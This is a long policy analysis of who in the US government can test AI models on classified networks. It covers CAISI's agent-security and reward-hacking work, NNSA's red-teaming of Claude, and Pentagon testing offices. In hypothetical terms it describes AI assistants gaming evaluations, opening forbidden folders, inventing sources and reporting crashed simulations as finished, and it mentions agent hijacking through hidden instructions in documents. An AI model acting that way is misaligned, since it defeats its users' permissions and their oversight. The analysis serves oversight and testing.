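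Each member contributes its expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Members jointly develop evaluation methods and benchmarks and assess risks, and they attack models to find their weaknesses. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, the leader of its generative AI program, according to PNNL (2024). Baweja described the job as evaluating models before deployment to find what risks they pose to the public and whether people could use them for harm.

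The taskforce could also let CAISI supply the test method without its staff seeing any secret files. For the shipping example, CAISI's staff could write the scenario and scoring rules on an unclassified network, using invented documents. Cleared staff from the NSA, or from whichever member ran the assistant, would move the test to the classified network, replace the invented documents with files that resembled real intelligence, and run it 200 times. They would send back only the result, such as 14 failures, after a reviewer had confirmed that the number revealed nothing classified. No public document appears to describe TRAINS doing this.

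There are reasons to doubt that the center could start soon. The taskforce's announced subjects, such as nuclear security, biological weapons and hacking, are nearly all matters for capability evaluations. The announcement doesn't give the chair the power to order a member to open its network. And according to Gold, the White House told CAISI at some point after early May to stay out of interagency meetings. It is unclear how long that lasted or whether it covered the taskforce, which could do little if its chair were barred from meeting the members.

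### Which teams work on behavior

As of September 30, 2026, CAISSI has six teams, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Only one clearly does behavioral work, though another does some.

| Team | Main work | Behavioral evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security | Attacks on AI agents, and agents that game their goals | Yes, mostly of models under attack |
| Applied Systems | How AI performs in real workplaces; whether tests measure what they should | In part |
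| Frontier Assessment | General capabilities of US and foreign models; infrastructure for fast, large evaluations | Little, though the infrastructure would help |
| Cyber | Offensive hacking ability | No |
| Chem/Bio | Chemical and biological capabilities | No |
| Partnerships | Agreements with developers; guidelines for industry and agencies | No, but it writes advice on deploying agents |

The Agent Security team studies agent hijacking, such as the attack using instructions hidden in a shipping document. For one set of tests, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It described the first experiments in January 2025 and released its improved code for anyone to use. An agency would need a very similar test environment to test the invented assistant.

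The center has also built a system that automatically searches for attacks, keeps and improves the ones that work, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST said in its March briefing that the center did this because security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model will hold up against an attacker who adapts.

Less of the work deals with misbehavior that no attacker caused. The Agent Security team does assess reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way its designers did not intend, and CAISI has published research on agents that cheat on evaluations. Cheating to finish a task is similar to opening a forbidden folder to meet a deadline.

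The Applied Systems team field-tests which systems people prefer and studies how much AI raises their productivity. This work could show that analysts like the assistant and work faster with it, even if it sometimes makes up a source. But the team also checks whether benchmarks are valid and briefs the intelligence agencies on measurement, so it would be useful in designing a behavioral test.

The mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior", but only in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. For American models, it stresses demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. In March, NIST sorted the center's evaluations into four groups: general capabilities, national security capabilities, Chinese models and the security of agents. So most of the 40 evaluations were probably not behavioral in the relevant sense. CAISI's staff could likely turn to behavioral tests of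 American models faster than the NSA's could, since they already have much of the software and the working habits. But they would have to drop other work, and none of the six teams was hiring at the end of September.

### Thirty people and $15 million

The center has a staff of roughly 30 and a budget of less than $15 million a year, according to Gold. Its British counterpart has about three times as many people. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, and the center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. Reports of a $10 million budget probably include only the appropriation.

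The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the jobs that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave the center. An "equipped" version would cost $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter, and a "limited" version $26 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written by a policy fellow around mid-2025, proposes a more ambitious plan for an enlarged center called "CAISI+". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes figures that lawmakers have proposed.

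| Proposal | Per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Roughly the present work, with a basis in law |
| Institute for Progress, "limited" | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing of new models, more work on Chinese ones |
| Institute for Progress, "equipped" | $84 million | Every relevant job in the AI Action Plan |
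| Great American AI Act, draft | $100 million | An enlarged center outside NIST that also licenses private auditors |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff and a high-security computing facility |

The Institute for Progress lists several questions that nobody in government has the resources to answer, including whether AI systems already on classified networks have exploitable weaknesses. That is a security question and only partly a behavioral one, but it does concern deployed models. The institute's budget puts computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, and its published breakdown has no separate item for a classified facility.

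The Federation's plan calls for an air-gapped facility that could withstand attacks by the most capable governments. This is because some evaluations require the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds the weights has to protect them from foreign spies. Other evaluations use secret data, such as nuclear weapons designs. The facility could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Protecting the chips is the harder part, and according to the plan, such a facility takes a long time to build. Until it was ready, the center would borrow the Energy Department's classified computers.

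The Federation's plan would also have the enlarged center test models for deception and power-seeking. None of the other proposals includes an explicit program for testing behavior. The facility would still not let CAISI observe a model in use. Its testers could try a copy of the assistant on realistic secret files, but the agency using it would have to provide the assistant's instructions, tools and permissions, and do so again whenever it changed them.

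### The center's troubles in 2026

The center lost much of its standing just as the models became more dangerous. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April, and the White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced Burns. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

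The center announced its three new agreements on May 5 and took the page down within days. A source told Axios that staff were instructed to remove it and given no explanation, according to *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. Gold's sources later said the White House had told the center that the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Both accounts can be true, since the staff may not have been told the reason. That reason is plausible because Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a central role in testing a month later, but it does not so easily explain why the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public.

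In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd's office objected that outside researchers build on these findings and that the center had exposed serious weaknesses in the Chinese DeepSeek models. The halt was either partial from the start or later relaxed, because NIST's page for the center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, about a week after the press first reported the halt. The center may be allowed to publish on Chinese models and not on American ones, which would fit the administration's priorities, but nobody has confirmed this.

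In June, CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among officials and business leaders close to the president.

Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In October, according to a White House official cited by Reuters, the administration planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had changed its instructions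 to the center's officials again by early November, asking them to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House will politicize the center's judgments and tone down or alter its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Neither side seems to have mentioned that the new arrangement could help testing on classified networks. If the October plan went ahead, CAISSI's senior people now work for the two officials who review the testing methods due under NSPM-11, and could press for proper behavioral tests. But if a test found that a model was misleading military planners, CAISSI's leaders would have to take the result to a White House that wants rapid adoption, and with public reports halted, outsiders might never learn of it.

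### Whether the bills in Congress would reach classified networks

A new law could give the Commerce Department the authority that CAISI lacks. The draft Great American AI Act would establish the center in law, with a director appointed by the Commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That would make the center harder to abolish, but it would not by itself give the center the right to enter another department's network.

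By early December, members of Congress had also made three broader proposals for frontier AI, each to create a regulator inside Commerce. None had become law, and none clearly gives that regulator power over models on classified networks.

The most detailed public text is the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license private organizations to assess the largest developers. Several of its definitions work against any role on the high side:

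- "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An assistant that opens the wrong folder would rarely come near this.
- The same definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", which would cover most official uses of a model.
- "Critical safety incident" includes a model's deception of its developer, under certain conditions. Deceiving an intelligence analyst would not meet that part of the definition.

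The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party in interstate or foreign commerce. A sale to the Pentagon might count, so a developer could have some duties over a model it supplies to the military. But those duties alone would not let a Commerce official test the model where it runs. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so these details may have changed.

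The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its three sponsors released an outline on November 19 and were still seeking advice on the bill's wording. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement does not mention classified networks. An order to stop a model everywhere could in principle apply to the copy on a classified network, but lawmakers would probably have to say so explicitly, and the Pentagon would likely object.

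Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This requirement could keep a bad model from reaching the government, but it would do little about one that starts to overstep after an agency has given it new tools and files.

In June, OpenAI proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier AI on government-owned systems unless it had gone through a recognized safety evaluation. Evaluators would test each system as deployed, with its safeguards and controls, instead of the model alone. OpenAI did not say whether the rule should cover classified networks or whether CAISSI would have to do the evaluating.

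## The view that the Energy Department's laboratories should do the testing

Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan for a larger Commerce center, the center would borrow the Energy Department's classified computers until it can build its own. It might be simpler for the Energy Department to do the testing itself.

The case rests mainly on Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside the department. They have classified supercomputers, a large cleared scientific staff and knowledge of weapons that no AI developer is allowed to hold. The department's 17 national laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, the Department of Energy AI Act. Many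 of the 17 do mostly open research, so that figure includes staff without clearances, but even a small fraction of it would far outnumber the Commerce center's staff of about 30.

Supporters could add that the weapons laboratories are used to judging weapons they can't fully test. After the US stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, the laboratories learned to vouch for the stockpile through simulations, partial experiments and reviews of one another's work. An AI assistant poses a similar problem, because no set of test scenarios can cover everything analysts will ask of it.

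Horizon points out that outside organizations run the laboratories, which also take on work for other agencies. An intelligence agency could therefore hire a laboratory to test its AI assistant without waiting for Congress to create a new testing body.

### Restricted data

Much of what these scientists know is "restricted data", a category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to make energy, except for information the government has since released. Most information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists. The government has long held that this applies even if a private person works it out independently.

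The department also grants its own clearances, called L and Q. People generally need a Q to see restricted data at the secret level or above. A top secret clearance from another agency is not enough by itself, though the Pentagon has arrangements for its own staff.

These rules leave a developer unable to check its own model. To know whether Claude had answered a question about warheads correctly, Anthropic's staff would need to know the correct answer. The company runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and relies on NNSA for them, as Anthropic explained in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.)

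The rules also limit who can help. An outside expert on deception in AI models might need a Q clearance to join a test at Los Alamos.

### How NNSA tested Claude

NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-documented case of the department testing a commercial model. Anthropic says the formal partnership began in February 2024, and the testing seems to have begun that April, six months before NSM-25 ordered such tests. NNSA's experts first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet. They then red-teamed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program that ran until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, and believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

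The testers wanted to know whether people could abuse Claude, for example to develop weapons. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that national security required testing whether AI can produce outputs that could pose nuclear or radiological risks. Such testing is capability evaluation. In August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, which would be much closer to behavioral testing. But Smith's statement and Anthropic's account both describe tests for dangerous nuclear knowledge, so Axios' later wording is probably imprecise.

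Each side had something to hide from the other. NNSA had to protect weapons secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

| Material | NNSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge behind the tests | Yes | No |
| Detailed results of the classified tests | Yes | No, only "high-level metrics and guidance" |
| List of warning signs in conversations | Wrote it | Yes |
| Invented test conversations | Yes | Yes |
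| Real users' conversations | Apparently not | Yes |

Anthropic doesn't publish the results either, so outsiders don't know how well Claude did. They also don't know how many questions the testers asked or how they scored the answers.

### The classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the two sides began to build a defense. They chose a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes the work roughly as follows:

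1. NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff could see.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
3. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
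4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA, which checked them against the right answers. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that about three quarters of the prompts were about nuclear weapons. If there were 300 prompts in total, roughly 220 were about nuclear weapons, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms on 80 harmless prompts is compatible with an underlying false alarm rate of nearly 4%, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of tests).

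Real traffic has a very different mix of conversations. Suppose that 100 in every million are about building a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of them, but with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is decent evidence that it works outside the original test, although Anthropic gives no detection rate for live traffic.

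All these numbers measure how well the classifier recognizes what users are asking about. They don't show whether Claude deceives people or exceeds its instructions.

### After the break with Anthropic

In February 2026, when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Salem (2026) reported in early March, in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology.

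The result of that review is not public. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had described the testing partnership as continuing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, just after the six months ran out, has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risks. The omission could mean that NNSA had stopped testing, or only that Anthropic had changed what it reports. The president's order does not settle whether NNSA stopped, because the NSA kept Mythos through the same dispute. Whether NNSA still tests Claude is best treated as unconfirmed.

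The dispute was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not the quality of the nuclear tests, but it could still have ended them. The laboratories belong to a department that takes orders from the president, so their testing of a company's models depends on that company staying on good terms with the administration.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

The laboratories also use commercial models in their own classified work. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory had always planned to move the machine to a secure network after an initial period of open research. The move was under way by May, according to the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025).

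By late August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on the classified network for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Their research topics included the aging of plutonium and protection against biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). NNSA's acting head, Teresa Robbins, spoke of using the agency's computers to support AI in analyzing diagnostic data, designing experiments and running facilities (NNSA, 2025).

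Neither announcement reports any test of how o3 behaves on Venado. Los Alamos said that earlier projects with OpenAI had improved AI safety and assessed the models' reasoning, but it gave no details and did not connect those projects with the classified installation. A behavioral test there might check whether the model invents a measurement when the plutonium data has a gap, or tells a scientist that a simulation has finished when it has crashed. The laboratory's staff could write such tests very well, and may have done so in secret.

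It is unclear whether Venado still runs o3. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, whereas Venado has 2,560 of the older Grace Hopper chips. If the Times was right, Venado may be unable to run OpenAI's latest models, and the department's advantage in classified computing is smaller than it appears. Los Alamos planned another AI machine for 2026, but intended it for basic research.

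The department has meanwhile been adding classified cloud computing. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, set up with Amazon Web Services, that is the first authorized to process secret restricted data across the whole nuclear weapons enterprise. It will connect NNSA's laboratories and factories and host the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission, a national program that Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The cloud could make classified testing easier by giving several sites the same tools, but the authorization is a form of security accreditation and does not show that anyone has tested the models.

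### What would carry over to tests of behavior

Some of NNSA's method would work for testing an assistant in daily use. Bringing the model to the secrets makes sense for any classified test, and the invented test material would be useful too. In the shipping example, intelligence officers could list the signs of failure, such as presenting a disputed claim as settled, and an uncleared expert could turn the list into scoring rules. This should be easier than it was for nuclear weapons, because a rule against opening another team's folder is not secret.

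Limited reports back to the company would work less well for tests of behavior than for tests of weapons knowledge. If NNSA warns Anthropic that Claude is too helpful on some weapons topic, the company can block the topic without learning the details. But if an agency tells a developer only that its assistant overstepped in 14 of 200 runs, the developer can't tell whether the deadline, the instructions or the file permissions caused it. Somebody who understands the model would have to read the transcripts, and on a classified network that person needs a clearance.

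The nuclear classifier would be nearly useless at the weapons laboratories. Detailed questions about warheads are a warning sign when they come from an anonymous member of the public, but staff at Los Alamos ask them as part of their jobs, and an assistant there needs to be able to answer them. Whether a request is proper there depends on the user's clearance and need to know, which the conversation may not reveal. To catch misconduct, a monitor would have to compare what the assistant did with what its user was allowed to do.

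The laboratories' knowledge of weapons is their rarest asset, but it doesn't help much in building a scenario that tempts an assistant to break its rules. The laboratories do employ AI researchers who could learn this work, and some already sit on the Commerce center's TRAINS Taskforce. But the laboratories' public record is in testing for dangerous capabilities, and most of it is one agency's work with one company.

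### Proposals to give the department the job

Officials who have suggested the department mostly had capability testing in mind. In mid-2025, when the Commerce center's future was in doubt, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Horizon thinks the laboratories could plausibly take on some of the center's work if the center shrinks.

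Trump's 2026 orders did not give the Energy Department that large a role. Executive Order 14409 gives the department no tasks. NSPM-11 gives it several, but these mainly involve applying AI to national security and supplying computing, including help with the planned AI test range.

Some members of Congress have considered moving the Commerce center to the Energy Department, or to the State Department or the Pentagon. According to Transformer, they reason that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with ensuring safety, while Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move is unlikely any time soon, according to Transformer.

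The Energy Department also has a similar conflict of interest. It is promoting AI in science through the Genesis Mission, and its laboratories are large customers of the companies they would test. Los Alamos says that the national laboratories use OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. Anthropic said when it announced its own Genesis Mission partnership with the department that it had already rolled out Claude at Livermore. A laboratory that found a serious fault in one of these models might have to take a popular tool away from its own scientists.

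The most ambitious proposal, and the one that clearly includes behavior, is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program of classified testing for models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a model and hand over its code, training data and weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day.

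The program would measure the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including weapons misuse, "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenarios". Scheming means deceiving the people who design or operate a system, for example by hiding its true abilities. Loss of control includes any case in which a system breaks its operators' rules or goes beyond the scope they intended. The invented assistant would meet that definition by opening the other team's folder, though this would rarely count as a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act.

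The bill also calls for independent outside assessments and blind evaluations, both classified, where feasible. The Energy Department would not need to have all the behavioral expertise itself if the outside assessors could get clearances. The testing would still focus on developers' models. Nothing in the text would let the department's testers onto another agency's network to examine an assistant with that agency's own instructions, tools and files.

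## The view that the agencies using the models should test them

An agency that tests its own AI assistant already has the instructions, tools and files that outside testers would have to ask for. Its staff also know the work the assistant is used for. In the shipping example, an outsider could count how often the model presents a disputed claim as settled, but the people who write such assessments know which disputes matter and what might happen to the ship if they get one wrong.

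The harm a mistake can do varies enormously between uses. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in this year's campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A 1% error rate would be a nuisance in meeting summaries, but in that target list it would mean about ten bad targets. Central Command is better placed than a laboratory in New Mexico to decide what error rate it can accept and what its officers must check before anyone fires.

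The armed forces' long-standing practice of operational testing also fits this view. They are supposed to test a weapon this way before they field it, and CDAO (2024) defined operational testing for AI as evaluating a system "performing representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries". For the invented assistant, that would mean having real analysts use it to meet a deadline on the agency's own network. Because this behavioral evaluation includes the users, it could also show whether analysts notice when the assistant makes up a source.

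### The Pentagon's testing offices

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, oversees this kind of testing. The services' own test organizations, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, run most of the tests and routinely handle secret work. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the office's manual on testing AI, covers special access programs, which are among the Pentagon's most secret.

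Much of the manual would work as instructions for a behavioral evaluation. Testers must evaluate the model together with its users and the rest of the system. They must keep one set of test data away from the developers, which makes it harder to tune the model to the test. They also measure how often the system performs unintended tasks, such as opening another team's folder, and they continue testing after the system enters service.

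However, the manual explicitly excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text. The Pentagon planned to add it when the testing procedures "mature". Unless it has since done so, the service test commands have no department-wide procedure for operationally testing the models now on classified networks.

A separate Department of Defense guide, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers tests that engineers run while building a system. The department acknowledges that the methods and tools for these tests are still emerging, and that a small change in input can produce a chaotic change in an AI system's behavior.

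In February 2024, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) gave Scale AI a one-year contract to build a framework for testing language models, with test sets for military tasks such as organizing the findings of after-action reports, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported. That December, CDAO (2024) advised embedding testing teams in generative AI pilots. It also published a toolkit for managing the risks of generative AI, announced in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

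The closest the office came to a behavioral evaluation was a pilot on military medicine, in which testers found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities in language models, including demographic biases. Officials would not tell DefenseScoop (2025) much more about the findings. The office could announce all of this work publicly, so it is little evidence of what the office can do on a classified network.

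In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness that could run on unclassified, classified and air-gapped systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026). The request suggests that the agencies did not already share a good one. No contract award has been confirmed.

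### The intelligence agencies

The best public example of an intelligence agency reviewing models itself comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. In September 2024 it launched a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). Reviewers evaluate how a program developed and tested its model, and how robust those procedures are, according to NGA (2024). This is different from the security accreditation of a network.

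AGAIM is for computer vision models, which identify things in pictures (DefenseScoop, 2024). By May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day process, and passing could give them an advantage in competing for contracts, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

The scheme shows that an intelligence agency can set up a review that covers whether a model works as well as network security. But NGA would need different tests for an assistant that writes, because a two-page assessment can mislead in many ways without containing a false sentence, while the question of whether a picture contains a missile launcher has a yes-or-no answer. The CIA and others may already have such tests and keep them secret, and the NSA and Cyber Command task force may be designing some.

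### The 2025 cut to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Military Times (2026).

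Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times (2025) reported at the time that it had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. Auditors later counted 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The cut removed about half of the people by the first count and three quarters of the authorized civilian positions by the second.

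The auditors work for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. In an appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), they listed civilian positions in each part of the office:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
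| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May 2025 column adds up to 89 instead of 126, perhaps because it leaves out directorates that no longer exist. One of the eliminated directorates handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and its staff would presumably have helped extend the AI manual to language models. In 2023 the office also had a chief learning and artificial intelligence officer, who presented its plans in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023). It is unclear who does this work now. The cyber program has nearly recovered, but it is more useful for testing whether an enemy can break into a system than for testing whether an assistant invents its sources.

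The reorganization also made classified work harder. GAO found that the office lost secure workspaces, which caused problems for staff overseeing classified programs, and that a halted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The remaining staff took on more programs, some in fields they did not know.

The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellations. But the list covers weapon programs, so an AI assistant that an agency buys as a cloud service may never have been a candidate for it.

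People disagree about how much harm the cut did. Former officials told Defense One that it might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025). Others said it could get weapons to troops faster but risk losing independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, connected the cut to the Pentagon's frontier AI contracts and said proper testing usually takes much longer than those contracts seemed to allow. GAO reported a greater risk of undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops undetected.

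Congress has tried to protect the office through section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the defense secretary to request enough money for it to do its job. In an August letter to Hegseth, members of the armed services committees said the department was not meeting this requirement and complained that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The act also directs the Pentagon to form a cross-functional team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. That provision is much more relevant to testing language models, although the department will still need people to apply the framework.

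### The audit of Responsible AI

The Pentagon's AI office is also short of staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, examines Responsible AI, the Pentagon's program for making AI safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions for this work in February 2026. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month.

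The council that coordinates the program across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials said they had other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit. Air Force officials told GAO's auditors that during the gap they had trouble learning what other parts of the department were doing. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to define how the council works and to address the staffing needs.

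GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 378. Still, the missing requirements are a problem for testers, who need to know what a system must not do before they can count its failures.

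These findings weaken the claim that the agencies using the models are ready to test them. They are weaker evidence against giving those agencies the job, because Congress could fund more testers at the Pentagon just as it could at the Commerce Department.

### What the president's memorandum requires

Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be" reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that it operates according to laws, policies and guidance. An agency in a hurry might argue that "designed to be" lets it rely on the developer's description of the design.

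The memorandum's definitions of the four properties make that argument hard to defend. Nobody can tell from a design document whether a system is reliable or robust. An agency also has to try steering, monitoring and correcting a model on its own network to know whether it can.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the White House did not say which office is responsible for assurance or direct any money to it. They are right that the White House did not say who runs the tests, since the NSA and the intelligence director only have to supply the methods.

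The governance policy due under section 3(c) could settle this. The White House gave the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified networks, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) until September 3 to issue the policy, including requirements for implementation and reporting. It is supposed to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for ordinary government systems, including OMB's memorandum M-25-21. Those rules require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards. If the new policy includes these requirements, agencies will have a clear duty to test models on classified networks. Whether the two bodies have issued the policy is unconfirmed.

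Commentators disagree about the memorandum's overall direction. Small Wars Journal emphasized its push for speed, whereas Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took it and the executive order on AI security as signs of a more cautious administration. Parts of the text support each reading, and an official who has to choose between them will probably look at which instructions have deadlines.

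### Judging one's own purchase

Those deadlines mostly favor adoption. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that requires it to deploy frontier models within 30 days of their release, and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the 30-day rule to NSPM-11, but the memorandum's public text only directs agencies to make the best models available "without delay".

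There are also more models to test. On May 1 the Pentagon went from one authorized frontier AI vendor on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in testing capacity, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In September it was preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Central Command could infer little about the replacement from whatever it had learned about Claude's errors in Maven. If each of the eight vendors released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would have 32 models a year to test, with 30 days for each.

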